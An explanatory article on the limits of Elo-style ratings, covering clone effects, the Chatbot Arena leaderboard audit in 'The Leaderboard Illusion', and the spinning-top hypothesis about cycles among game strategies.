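Adding a second copy of C has exactly the same effect on the ratings as making A and B play C twice as often. The two copies get the same rating, and the games between them are consistent with that, so they change nothing. Adding copies therefore doesn't distort the ratings in an additive game, where the schedule doesn't affect them either.

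Balduzzi and colleagues point out that anyone who controls the pool can use this to inflate a rating, by adding copies of an opponent that their agent beats. It can also happen without any intent. In population-based training, a program trains many agents at once and copies the more successful ones. If Elo ratings decide which agents count as successful, the copying changes the ratings that guide the next round of copying. (Some rating methods based on Nash equilibria are immune to clones.)

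### What Elo gets right

Hamilton and colleagues' paper also contains the main theoretical defence of Elo. If the schedule stays fixed and connects all the players, directly or through chains of opponents, exactly one set of final ratings exists, apart from the choice of average. Such a set exists because ratings that are far out of line move back on average, so the average change must be zero at some set of ratings. To see why there is only one, suppose two different sets with the same average both had zero average change. Among the players whose ratings rise most from the first set to the second, at least one plays somebody outside that group. The second set predicts a higher total for that player than the first does, so they can't both match the player's actual score.

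These final ratings are also the maximum-likelihood fit, so no other assignment of one number per player, put through Elo's formula, predicts the games on that schedule with a lower log loss. This is true even of the misleading ratings for A, B and C in that round robin.

The guarantee does not cover platforms that pair players with similar ratings, as many do. On these platforms, the ratings affect who plays whom, which in turn affects the ratings. Hamilton and colleagues note that the ratings may never settle under such adaptive pairing.

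How much does all this matter in practice? Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight sets of real results, including chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. They rejected the model on all eight. They then had several rating systems predict each game from the ones before it. One rival to Elo was a multidimensional model built from several disc games, and another simply used each pair's past win rate. These are the log losses for four of the eight:

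| | Players | Games per player | Elo | Disc games | Pair by pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 7,245 | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| StarCraft II | 22,056 | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Hearthstone decks | 27 | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Chatbot Arena | 129 | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

Plain Elo beat the disc model on five of the eight datasets and lost narrowly on chess. Tang and colleagues explain this by splitting the total loss into misspecification, the error that remains even with the model's best possible settings, and regret, the extra loss from not knowing those settings in advance. A model that can represent cycles has less misspecification but many more numbers to learn. The tennis data contain 190,000 matches and 26 million possible pairs of players, so most pairs never met, and a separate win rate for each pair can't be estimated reliably. In simulations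 with plenty of games per player, the richer models overtook Elo when the true game wasn't Bradley-Terry. The card game Hearthstone, with 27 types of deck and thousands of games for each, fits that pattern.

Elo's success in tennis shows that there is too little data to exploit whatever the model misses. Tennis may still not be additive, though rejecting the model doesn't show that tennis has cycles.

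Chatbot Arena has plenty of data, about 180 votes per pair of models on average, yet the disc model still gained nothing there. The evidence against Bradley-Terry was also weaker, since the first version of the test failed to reject it and only a second version did, with a p-value of 0.001. These results suggest that the votes are close to additive on average. But log loss is not very sensitive to errors that can change the order of a leaderboard. Getting the gap between two evenly matched models wrong by ten rating points raises log loss by only about 0.0004, and ten points can move a model several places near the top.

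*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) offers a more recent defence of Elo. It compares ranking methods by how quickly each gets close to the correct order as results come in, and Elo was consistently among the better ones. On data from eight agents playing 57 Atari games, Elo's average error in finding and ordering the top three was 0.033, compared with 0.242 for averaging the game scores and 0.019 for the best method, Soft Condorcet Optimization, which looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. The experiments assume that a single correct ranking exists. In the simulated data the researchers drew one at random, and for Atari they used the ranking that disagrees least with the 57 separate games. The results are good evidence that Elo finds a ranking efficiently, but they can't show how well it works when no correct ranking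 exists.

### How Chatbot Arena fits its ratings

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, became the best-known public leaderboard for language models. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or calls a tie. The site initially updated Elo ratings after each vote. It later switched to fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, and it rescales the model's estimates into an "Arena score".

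The ratings are the coefficients of a logistic regression fitted to the votes. Each vote is one row, with +1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 for all the others. In an unweighted fit, every vote counts equally, so pairs that the site shows more often have more influence. Models that were never compared directly still get comparable ratings through shared opponents, on the assumption that the log-odds of A beating C equal the log-odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C.

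Some errors in the ratings come from the one-number model and would remain even with unlimited votes spread evenly over every pair. Others come from faults in the data, which would distort the ratings even if the votes were perfectly additive. The best-known criticism of the site is mostly about the data, although the effects of the faults it describes depend partly on the model.

### Uneven sampling and retired models

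In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited about two million battles (the site's word for comparisons) covering 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they began the audit after noticing that one of those models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

The audit found large differences in how often models appeared. On its busiest day, a model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of the battles. The peak was 22% for xAI and 3.3% for Reka, a small start-up. These peaks come from a sample of about 5,800 battles over three months, so a single day's figure is rough, and comparing the highest days probably exaggerates the usual difference. The shares over the whole audit are more reliable. Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%,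 while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

If the votes were additive, uneven sampling would affect only precision. A model with ten times the votes would have an error margin about a third as wide, but no model's rating would rise or fall on average. If they aren't additive, Hamilton and colleagues' theorem applies, and a model that does well against the most frequently shown opponents gets a higher rating than an even schedule would give it. Singh and colleagues did not measure the size of this effect on the real leaderboard. Tang and colleagues' results suggest it is modest for most models but don't rule out shifts of a few places.

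The site's founders had proposed choosing the pairs for which one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most. Singh and colleagues saw no sign that the site used this rule and recommend adopting it. The rule would make the ratings more precise for a given number of votes, but the schedule would still be uneven, so the ratings would still depend on who meets whom. Weighting each vote in inverse proportion to how often its pair appears would come closer to a full round robin, provided that every pair has met.

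Models also leave the site. Singh and colleagues counted 205 of the 243 models as silently retired, meaning they had almost stopped appearing in battles, while the site's code listed only 47 as retired. The votes on a retired model come from a different mix of prompts than the votes on a new one, because the mix changes over time. English prompts fell from over 80% of the total to nearly 50% between April 2023 and January 2025, and Russian prompts rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024.

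Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task to see how retiring one model could affect the ranking. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% on the second. Most of the first thousand battles used the first kind of task, and most of the next thousand used the second. When D was retired halfway through, B and C moved up the fitted ranking, while A and D moved down. B would beat D 55% of the time on an even mix of tasks, but D was retired before the second kind became common, so the ratings still reflected a win rate for B close to 90%.

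This example has both kinds of fault. The fault in the data is that D's votes stop halfway. But if each pair's winning chances were additive and the same on both tasks, D's departure would only have made the ratings less precise. The other fault is that one number per model can't show that D is bad at one kind of task and good at another.

A second simulation tested the effect of the data alone. Seven models had fixed true ratings from 1000 to 1450, and the Elo formula set their winning chances, so the one-number model was correct. The fit recovered the true order when 2,000 battles were spread over all the pairs, but it put the four weakest models in the wrong order when the same number of battles were confined to a few pairings. This is probably because errors add up along a chain of comparisons. If the pool breaks into groups that never meet, models in different groups can't be compared.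 If one group wins every battle against another, the best-fitting gap between them is infinite. Singh and colleagues argue that retiring many models could split the real site's pool in this way, but they don't show that it has.

### Near-duplicate models and repeated prompts

Companies could also privately test several versions of a model on the site and publish only the one they chose. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google. These attributions are approximate because they rely on the models' answers about their own origin.

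They then tried it themselves by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each way, so the 17-point gap is consistent with chance. It corresponds to a predicted win rate of only 52%. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

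Anyone who enters many copies and keeps the best score gets a rating that is too high on average. This is a fault in the data, since it would happen even if votes were perfectly additive. The size of the gain is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. A technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation took the highest of several random draws from a bell curve and never fitted a Bradley-Terry model, so its result depended entirely on the spread chosen for the curve. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the site's operators welcomed some of the criticism and said they planned improvements. Arena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in.

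A rough calculation supports the smaller number for identical copies. With 3,000 votes, chance alone moves a rating by about 6 points either way, and the luckiest of 50 copies would typically be rated about 14 points too high. If the versions really differ, the gain can be much larger, but part of it is real because the company has picked the version that voters like best. Whether the leaderboard should measure voters' taste depends on its purpose, and changing the rating formula would not settle that question.

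Singh and colleagues measured only the scores of the copies themselves, so none of this demonstrates the clone effect that moved B above A, in which extra copies change everyone else's ratings. In principle, dozens of similar models in the pool could still raise the ratings of rivals that do well against that family.

Prompts can be near-duplicates too. Among 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere received from the site between November 2024 and April 2025, deduplication removed 20% of the prompts on average and 26.5% in the worst month. Of the December prompts, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A repeated prompt works like a cloned task, because the skill it tests counts more than once. That may be fair if the aim is to reflect what visitors ask. The site also has measures against duplicates, so the effect on published scores is probably smaller than these percentages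 suggest.

Repetition also makes it easier to train for the test. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of one model on different mixes of data. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on a set of prompts taken from the site. The version trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%, though its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, was slightly lower, at 65.9% compared with 66.5%. An AI model judged the comparisons, so the win rates are estimates of how people would have voted. The model did improve on Arena-style prompts, and a rating fitted to those prompts would correctly reflect that.

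The audit stopped in April 2025, and the site may have changed its practices since then. Later criticism does not necessarily include new measurements. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), for example, bases its case against the leaderboard's sampling on Singh and colleagues' findings.

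## The spinning-top hypothesis

How much cycles harm a rating depends on the skill levels at which they occur. A cycle among beginners matters little to someone who wants to know which of two grandmasters is stronger. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed the Game of Skill hypothesis about where cycles occur in the kinds of games people enjoy playing. A game's strategies can be represented as a stack ordered by strength, with the best at the top and the ones that lose to everybody at the bottom. The stack's width at each height represents the amount of cycling among strategies of that strength. According to the hypothesis, the stack is tall, widest at middling skill and narrow at both ends, like a spinning top.

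The height of a strategy is its transitive strength. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest measuring height by mean win rate or by Nash cluster (a grouping explained below), and width by the length of the longest cycle or the size of a cluster. These measures don't always agree.

### Reasons for the shape

The top is tall because people keep playing games in which they improve with practice and start to beat less experienced players, and such games require many levels of skill. A single round of rock-paper-scissors against a stranger has no such levels. People who compete at rock-paper-scissors play repeated rounds against opponents whose habits they can study, which makes it a richer game than the three-by-three payoff table describes.

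The spinning top is wide in the middle because a good game offers several styles of play at the same level. Some openings in chess and Go do well against certain other openings without being better in general. So two players of equal overall strength can have a lopsided record against each other, and the loser learns what to work on.

Czarnecki and colleagues expect style to matter less as players improve, so that results among the strongest depend mostly on skill. They base this on experience of such games and don't derive it from anything more basic. At the bottom, they argue, few strategies lose to everyone, because doing so takes deliberate effort. Without such strategies, the shape would be a cone standing on a wide base. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), one referee objected that nobody builds agents to lose and suggested random play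 as a more natural floor. The lower tip matters little for ratings anyway, because rated players are usually trying to win.

### Signalling through moves

The main theoretical support for the wide middle is a theorem about very long cycles. Its proof relies on the fact that two players who recognise each other can arrange the result of their game in advance.

If each player in a game begins with two harmless moves, each a choice between two options, those moves can encode four numbers: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Four strategies can each take one of these numbers and share a table, filled in any way, that fixes which of them beats which. When two of them meet, each plays its own number, reads the opponent's number from the opponent's opening moves, and looks up the result. If the table has 10 beating 01, they follow an agreed sequence of moves that ends in a win for 10. Such a sequence always exists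 because the opening moves haven't ruled out a win for either side. Each of the four counts as a single strategy, including its rules for encoding its number and looking up the result.

Czarnecki and colleagues call a game *n*-bit communicative if each player can send the other *n* bits while both a win and a loss are still possible. A choice between two moves carries one bit, and a choice among *m* moves carries log₂ *m* bits. By their Theorem 1, such a game contains every possible win-loss pattern among 2ⁿ strategies, rounded down to a whole number. One such pattern numbers the strategies and has each beat all those with lower numbers, except that the lowest beats the highest, which creates a cycle through all of them.

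| Game | Bits each player can send | Strategies the theorem covers |
|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0 | 1 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5.58 | 47 |
| Go, full board | at least 1,000 | at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| StarCraft, ten minutes | at least 36,000 | at least 2³⁶⁰⁰⁰ |

Rock-paper-scissors ends after one move, so the players have no time to signal. It still has a cycle of three, so the theorem gives only a minimum. Czarnecki and colleagues also devised a small game about guessing a single bit, in which the players can send two bits. The theorem covers four strategies in this game, but the full game has 161 strategies and more than 140 cycles.

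"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" calculates how much information players can signal through their moves in tic-tac-toe by working backwards from the end of the game. At each position, the player to move can use some of the available moves as a code. Using more moves sends more information now, but each of those moves must leave both players enough room to signal later. The best compromise gives 5.58 bits, which probably corresponds to exactly 48 strategies, because log₂ 48 is 5.585 and the choices multiply to a whole number. The paper counts about 10⁵⁶⁷ tic-tac-toe strategies that behave differently, so the theorem covers a minute fraction of them.

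The construction for Go sets aside the centre of the 361-point board and gives each player 180 of the remaining points. Each player fills their own half, and the order in which they place their stones encodes a message. There are 180 choices for the first stone, 179 for the second, and so on, so each message can carry about 1,094 bits. After 360 moves, the board looks the same whatever the messages were. Black, who moves next, either resigns or takes the centre and captures every white stone.

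In StarCraft, two players could bring their units within sight of each other and make tiny turns that have no effect on the battle. At 60 actions a second and one bit per action, these turns could transmit 36,000 bits in ten minutes.

### From long cycles to a spinning top

The theorem covers every win-loss pattern, including strict rankings, so the same construction proves that Go contains 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies in perfect order, with no cycles among them. The theorem shows that the space of strategies is enormous and contains all sorts of arrangements, but not how common each one is.

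The theorem also doesn't single out games that people enjoy. Another referee pointed out in the NeurIPS reviews that almost any game with several moves, however dull, allows this kind of signalling, and that the paper had no theory of how large the cycles are at each level of skill. Czarnecki and colleagues say that the theorem does not prove the spinning-top shape. They treat long cycles as one prediction of the hypothesis, which the theorem confirms, and rely on experiments with nine games to support the rest.

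Czarnecki and colleagues put the signalling strategies in the thick middle of the top, arguing that they aim neither to win nor to lose. That is plausible for strategies that fill half a Go board in a coded order whatever the opponent does. But the theorem fixes only their results against one another. A signalling strategy could drop the code as soon as the opponent made a move that didn't fit it, and play as well as possible from then on. It would lose on purpose to a few partners but might do well against everybody else, so its height in the top would depend on how it played outside the code.

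In either version the cycle exists because some players throw games. It is no evidence that players who are all trying to win form cycles. (The Go program KataGo, which is far stronger than any human, does lose to some much weaker opponents, but researchers learned this from actual games.)

A simple argument supports the narrow upper tip, at least for some games. Every member of a cycle loses to another member, so a strategy that never loses can't be in one. Go has no hidden information or chance, and its usual scoring prevents draws, so one colour can force a win. Czarnecki and colleagues count a match as two games with the colours swapped. A perfect player wins at least one of the two, so it never loses the match and can't be in a cycle. The same reasoning applies to chess and tic-tac-toe, where a perfect player at least draws every match.

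Perfect play on a full-size Go board is far out of reach, though, and the argument doesn't show how quickly the spinning top narrows as play approaches perfection. The best existing players could still be at a skill level where cycles are common. The argument also doesn't extend to games with hidden information, such as StarCraft, where the best approach may be to vary one's play unpredictably and every fixed strategy may have a counter.

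Czarnecki and colleagues examined the narrowing directly in tic-tac-toe by recalculating the theorem's bound for players that look a fixed number of moves ahead. The bound drops rapidly as players look further ahead, because they have fewer moves to spare for signalling. This calculation has the advantage of not depending on a sample of players. But the bound is a minimum, and a smaller minimum doesn't prove that there are fewer cycles.

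The bulge may also have a more ordinary explanation. The referee who questioned the theorem asked whether a random table of results would produce the same bell shape. The paper's supplement contains a model that goes some way towards an answer. Each strategy gets a skill score $S_i$ from a bell curve, and each pairing gets a random adjustment:

$$f(i, j) = S_i - S_j + \tfrac{1}{2}(W_{ij} - W_{ji})$$

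Here $f(i,j)$ is the advantage of strategy *i* over strategy *j*, and the *W* terms are random numbers that stand for how well particular styles match up. Cycles form mainly among strategies of similar skill, because a large gap in skill outweighs the *W* terms. With 1,000 strategies, about 197 have skill within a quarter of a standard deviation of the average. A band of the same width that starts two standard deviations above the average holds only about 17. The crowded band has far more chances for a cycle, so the model produces a spinning top even though style matters just as much at high skill as at average skill.

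This makes the overall shape more believable, because it takes so little to produce, but it also makes the shape weaker evidence that style fades with skill. Testing that claim would require comparing equally large groups of players at different levels. After seeing the model, the referee still wanted to know whether random games with many moves have a skill axis at all.

Czarnecki and Gidel later worked with Bertrand on the paper about Elo's limitations, whose title describes real-world games as transitive. This need not contradict their earlier work, because Bertrand and colleagues call a game transitive if its largest disc is transitive, and such a game can still contain many cycles.

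### Layers and Nash clusters

Czarnecki and colleagues begin with an idealised spinning top, a layered game, to derive consequences for training. Every strategy in a layered game belongs to exactly one layer and beats every strategy in the layers below, so all cycles lie within layers. From the top down, the layers never get smaller until the widest one, and never get larger after it.

Every finite game fits this definition if all its strategies are put in a single layer, which is the only option for rock-paper-scissors. A strict ranking also fits, with one strategy per layer, but its shape is a thin pole. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) notes that a spinning-top shape needs more than two layers, with sizes that strictly rise and then strictly fall.

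Layers are also fragile. Here is an invented game with five strategies, where 1 means that the row player wins and −1 means that the row player loses:

| | Expert | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rock | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paper | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Scissors | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Novice | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Expert beats everyone and has a layer to itself. Rock, Paper and Scissors form a cycle, so they share a layer. Novice loses to everyone except Scissors, but that one win puts it in the same layer as those three. In a large game, a few upsets of this kind can merge nearly all the layers into one.

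Nash clustering, a less strict method, finds the Nash equilibrium of the whole game and puts the strategies it uses into the first cluster. It then removes them and repeats the process on the remaining strategies until none are left. In this game, the first equilibrium is to play Expert every time, so Expert is the first cluster. Without Expert, the equilibrium is to play Rock, Paper and Scissors each a third of the time. Novice would lose to two of the three and beat one, so the equilibrium doesn't use it. Rock, Paper and Scissors therefore form the second cluster, and Novice forms the third. The cluster sizes are 1, 3 and 1, a very small version of the spinning-top shape.

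Scissors and Novice are at the same height when measured by mean win rate, since each beats one of its four opponents. Nash clustering puts Scissors higher because Scissors belongs to a mixture that Novice can't beat on average.

A higher cluster is better than a lower one as a group, although individual members can lose, as Scissors does to Novice. To compare groups, Czarnecki and colleagues use relative population performance, a measure from the 2019 paper by Balduzzi and colleagues. Each group chooses the best mixture of its members to play against the other group, and the measure is the average result. Theorem 2 states that no cluster does worse than even against any cluster below it. This is because a cluster's own mixture is an equilibrium of everything left when the cluster formed, which included all the lower clusters, so nothing in them can beat the mixture on average.

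Cluster size is an imperfect measure of cycling. Suppose Expert had a twin that drew with it and also beat everyone else. An equilibrium could use either twin or any mixture of them. To get a single answer, Czarnecki and colleagues choose the most evenly spread equilibrium, which uses both, so the first cluster would have two members and no cycle. They acknowledge that this choice can make the upper end of the top look heavier than necessary. They also delete strategies with identical results, but this would keep all perfect players that draw with one another and differ in how often they beat weak opponents. In a game like tic-tac-toe, the first cluster can therefore be large even though none of its members is in a cycle.

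### How many opponents training needs

In the five-strategy game, a program that trains by self-play can get stuck. If it starts as Scissors and switches to any strategy that beats its current one, it might become Novice, then Rock, then Paper and then Scissors again. Each version beats the previous one, but the program never finds Expert.

If a new strategy must beat Rock, Paper and Scissors, only Expert qualifies. Theorem 3 generalises this. If the training opponents include a whole Nash cluster, any strategy that beats all of them comes from a higher cluster. Suppose the new strategy came from the same cluster or a lower one. It would have been among the strategies remaining when the cluster formed, so it couldn't beat the cluster's equilibrium mixture on average. But it beats every strategy in that mixture, so it must beat the mixture too, which is a contradiction. The program doesn't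 have to detect that it has covered a cluster, and it doesn't need any weaker opponents.

The theorem requires a win over every opponent. A better-than-even average against them is enough only if the average uses the equilibrium's weights. With equal weights, a newcomer could make up for losses to important members of the cluster by beating unimportant ones.

A separate result, Proposition 3, deals with how many opponents a program has to keep. In each round, the program adds a strategy that beats everyone in its current population and drops one member to keep the size fixed. In a layered game, this process reaches the top if the population is at least as large as the highest layer any member has reached. If all the members are still below the widest layer, the population has to be as large as that layer.

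The newcomer beats the strongest member, so it can't come from a lower layer. It can come from the same layer, but only if that layer still has a strategy that beats everyone in the population. Once the population contains the whole layer, no such strategy is left, and the next newcomer has to come from a higher layer. For this to work, the program has to drop its oldest members first. If it kept dropping the newest, it could replace Rock with Paper, Paper with Scissors and Scissors with Rock forever, alongside opponents too weak to stop the cycle.

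The five-strategy game has layers of one and four strategies, so four opponents are guaranteed to be enough. One opponent is too few, but two are enough if the program always drops the older one. The proposition therefore gives a sufficient number of opponents, but not always the smallest.

If layers get smaller towards the top, strong programs need fewer opponents to train against than mediocre ones. Czarnecki and colleagues use this to explain why successful game-playing systems trained in such different ways. A program that can search ahead, or that begins by imitating people, starts higher up and skips much of the wide middle. AlphaGo needed only earlier versions of itself as opponents, whereas AlphaStar trained against a large league that included "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. This explanation assumes that the hypothesis is true and that these projects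 came close to the best possible play, so it doesn't test either assumption.

The theorems are hard to apply. Nobody can find the size of the widest layer without going through the entire game tree, and anyone who could do that could solve the game. Sanjaya and colleagues add that covering one Nash cluster guarantees progress only in the next round, because the population may not cover the following cluster. The result about population size also assumes true layers, which Nash clusters only approximate. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) write in *A-PSRO*, a paper on a later training method, that programs that deliberately seek out varied opponents find useful new strategies more easily, but their training isn't guaranteed to approach an equilibrium.

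The referees commonly complained that the paper lacked practical advice. NeurIPS accepted it as a borderline case, hoping its new perspective would lead to further ideas.

### Blotto and poker

The game Colonel Blotto has a very different shape. Each player secretly divides a fixed number of soldiers among several battlefields, and whoever sends more soldiers to a field wins it. With six soldiers and three fields, the division 3-2-1 beats 2-1-3 by winning the first two fields. Similarly, 2-1-3 beats 1-3-2, and 1-3-2 beats 3-2-1. All three divisions use the same numbers in different orders, so none can be a more skilful choice than the others.

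Czarnecki and colleagues studied a version of Blotto with ten soldiers and five fields, which has about 1,000 strategies, and found that the Nash clusters kept growing as strength increased. They attribute this to the fields being interchangeable. If an equilibrium uses one division of soldiers, the most even equilibrium uses every reordering of it equally often. Sending all ten soldiers to one field is a weak plan with only five versions, while 4-3-2-1-0 has 120. Strong play consists largely of choosing unpredictably among many equivalent divisions, so the stack of strategies does not narrow at the top.

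The original paper presents Blotto, a symmetric zero-sum game, as an exception, so the hypothesis does not apply to every such game. Hu and colleagues nevertheless write that earlier research has shown that symmetric zero-sum games in general resemble a spinning top.

Czarnecki and colleagues reply, in effect, that Blotto is a game for theorists and that people would find it hard to randomise over so many options. That is reasonable, but the hypothesis risks becoming circular if every game with the wrong shape is judged not to be a "real world" game. Poker is a harder case. The supplement reports that Kuhn poker, a simplified version with three cards and 64 strategies, has a shape similar to Blotto's. Such a small game is weak evidence about full poker, but full poker also involves hidden cards and unpredictable play, and many people enjoy it.

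Czarnecki and colleagues conclude that some classic games from game theory pose challenges that may not matter for AI in real games. The referee who questioned the theorem drew nearly the opposite lesson. Researchers study board games partly as stand-ins for other strategic situations, such as bargaining, and if popular games have an unusual shape, methods that work on them may not carry over.

### Similar players as a rival explanation

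A group of players can also have few cycles because its members are alike, whatever the shape of the game. Cebra and Strang (2024), in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, describe each player by a list of traits and assume that small changes in traits lead to small changes in results. When all the players are close together, the advantage of player *x* over player *y* is approximately

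$$f(x, y) \approx r(x) - r(y) + \text{a small remainder}$$

where *r* is a rating that depends on the player's traits. If the players' traits lie within a distance $\kappa$ of one another, the differences in rating are of size $\kappa$, while the remainder, which is the source of any cycles, is of size $\kappa^2$. In squared terms, as in the Hodge decomposition, the transitive part is proportional to $\kappa^2$ and the cyclic part to at most $\kappa^4$. Making the players twice as similar therefore cuts the cyclic share to about a quarter. In the limit, the chance that the group contains any cycle at all falls to zero.

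The exception is a group clustered around a balance point, where no small change in traits gives an advantage. The rating differences then shrink as fast as the remainder, and cycles can persist however similar the players become, provided they differ in more than one trait. For example, in a group of players who all choose rock, paper and scissors about equally often, a slight preference for any one of them helps against some opponents and hurts against others.

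Top players learn from the same games and copy one another's best ideas, and that alone could keep cycles rare among them. A search for unusual high-level strategies that nobody plays yet should turn up few new cycles if the game itself narrows, but could turn up many if the players are merely alike. Cebra and Strang point to Go, which has a reputation as highly transitive. Researchers found cycles there when they trained programs specifically to beat the strongest Go programs or to play in varied styles.

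## How much cycling has been found

Researchers have counted cycles in small board games, StarCraft II, human chess and contests between language models, and they have usually found some. The counts are hard to compare because each depends on which players take part, how many games each pair plays and what the researchers count. Some patterns that seem to support the spinning top would appear in almost any table of results.

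### Board games between search programs

Czarnecki and colleagues tested their hypothesis on nine games. Eight were board games: tic-tac-toe, a reversed tic-tac-toe in which making a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, and Go and the wall-building game Quoridor, each on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. The ninth was StarCraft II. Their evidence about Go comes from boards with 9 or 16 points, compared with 361 on a full board.

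For each board game, they built 2,000 players from standard search programs:

| Kind of player | Settings | Players |
|---|---|---|
| Searches ahead and tries to win | up to 9 moves ahead, in two variants | 950 |
| Searches ahead and tries to lose | up to 9 moves ahead, in two variants | 900 |
| Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out sample games to choose a move | 10, 100 or 1,000 simulations | 150 |

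Each setting came in 50 versions with different random seeds, which are numbers that fix a program's random choices. Each version therefore always plays the same way against the same opponent, so luck can't have produced the cycles. Every pair of players played twice, swapping who went first. After removing players with identical results, Czarnecki and colleagues had about 1,000 left per game.

Czarnecki and colleagues found the spinning-top shape in all eight games. On the 3×3 Go board, for example, the Nash clusters (the groupings explained in the previous section) were largest at medium strength and shrank quickly at higher and lower strengths. Even the strongest clusters on that board had several members, which the researchers attributed to the game's symmetries.

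The way Czarnecki and colleagues built the players explains part of this shape. Nearly half the players were trying to lose, and were included specifically to find the lower tip. The sampling may also partly explain the upper tip. The seed affects the basic search program only when the search doesn't reach the end of the game, because the program then moves at random. A program that looks nine moves ahead in tic-tac-toe always reaches the end, so all 50 seeds should produce identical players, and removing duplicates leaves just one. A program that looks one move ahead moves at random for most of the game, so its seeds produce many different players. The same applies to the programs that try to lose. The sample therefore has more variety in the middle than at either end, at least in games short enough to search completely. This effect should be weaker in Connect Four, which can last 42 moves.

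Czarnecki and colleagues also used the sampled players to simulate training. They started with a population of the weakest players and, in each round, replaced its oldest member with the weakest player that could beat the current population on average. Small populations cycled in every board game. Larger ones reached a higher level before they stopped improving, and above a certain size nearly all of them reached the strongest players. A population of one was enough in an artificial Elo game, which has no cycles, but no population size was enough in a fully cyclic disc game.

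This is more direct evidence that the cycles matter, because they stopped the simulated training. But always choosing the weakest eligible newcomer makes training more likely to get stuck. Czarnecki and colleagues chose this rule to offset the large number of strong players in their samples, so the population sizes they found may not apply to ordinary training.

### The limit on cycles at each level

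Finding the longest cycle in a large table is computationally very hard, so Czarnecki and colleagues counted only cycles of three. Every such cycle through a player includes one opponent the player beats and one opponent that beats the player. The number of cycles through a player therefore can't be greater than the player's wins multiplied by its losses. In a group of 100 players with no even pairings, the limits are as follows:

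| Opponents beaten | Opponents lost to | Most cycles of three possible | Average if the opponents' own results are coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 95 | 4 | 380 | 190 |
| 75 | 24 | 1,800 | 900 |
| 50 | 49 | 2,450 | 1,225 |
| 25 | 74 | 1,850 | 925 |
| 5 | 94 | 470 | 235 |
| 0 | 99 | 0 | 0 |

In any game, a plot of cycles against win rate must fall to zero at both ends, because a player who always wins or always loses cannot be part of a cycle. The low counts there are therefore not evidence that style matters less among experts. The higher counts in the middle are slightly more informative. They show that cycles exist, since a strict ranking would produce none, but not that middling players are especially prone to them.

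The total number of three-way cycles has a similar limitation, because it measures how evenly the wins are spread. In any trio without a cycle, exactly one player beats both of the others. A player with *w* wins does this in *w*(*w* − 1)/2 trios. Summing this over all players gives the number of trios that form a ranking, and the rest are cycles. Two tables with the same list of win totals therefore have the same number of three-way cycles, however much the individual results differ.

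One remedy is to divide each player's number of cycles by the product of its wins and losses. A player with 50 wins, 49 losses and 245 cycles would then score 10%, as would a player with 95 wins, 4 losses and 38 cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues used the raw counts.

Nash clusters don't have this limit. In Colonel Blotto they keep growing towards the top, so the method doesn't force the upper end to be narrow. Czarnecki and colleagues also tested the method on "noisy Elo" games. They gave 1,000 players ratings spread evenly between 0 and 2000, calculated the winning chances with a version of the Elo formula, and added random errors of three sizes. Without the errors, the game had no cycles. The clusters in the noisy games also grew with strength instead of bulging in the middle. Adding noise to a ranking therefore doesn't automatically produce a spinning top, which makes the cluster results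 for the board games more convincing.

A second control, the random game described in the previous section, weakens them again because it does produce a spinning top. Unlike in the noisy Elo games, its skill scores follow a bell curve instead of being evenly spread, and the noise is added to the advantage itself instead of to a winning chance. Czarnecki and colleagues didn't vary these two differences separately. If the shape arises because skill scores crowd near the middle, as they suggest, it depends heavily on how many players of each strength are in the sample.

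The board-game experiments show that these games contain cycles and that the clusters in these samples were largest at middling skill levels. They don't show whether strong players would form fewer cycles than middling ones if a sample had equally many distinct players at both levels.

### StarCraft II

The StarCraft II results come from 900 agents in the league that DeepMind used to train AlphaStar. The agents played the full game with all three races. Czarnecki and colleagues used the existing payoff table without playing new games. The results again formed a spinning top, which is odd because no AlphaStar agent tried to lose.

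Czarnecki and colleagues attribute the lower tip to the training process. DeepMind trained each new agent to beat the earlier ones, but the earliest agents could not learn to defend against their successors, so they lost to nearly every other agent, much as agents designed to lose would. The researchers say that the table therefore describes the game as AlphaStar's training shaped it, and not necessarily StarCraft II itself.

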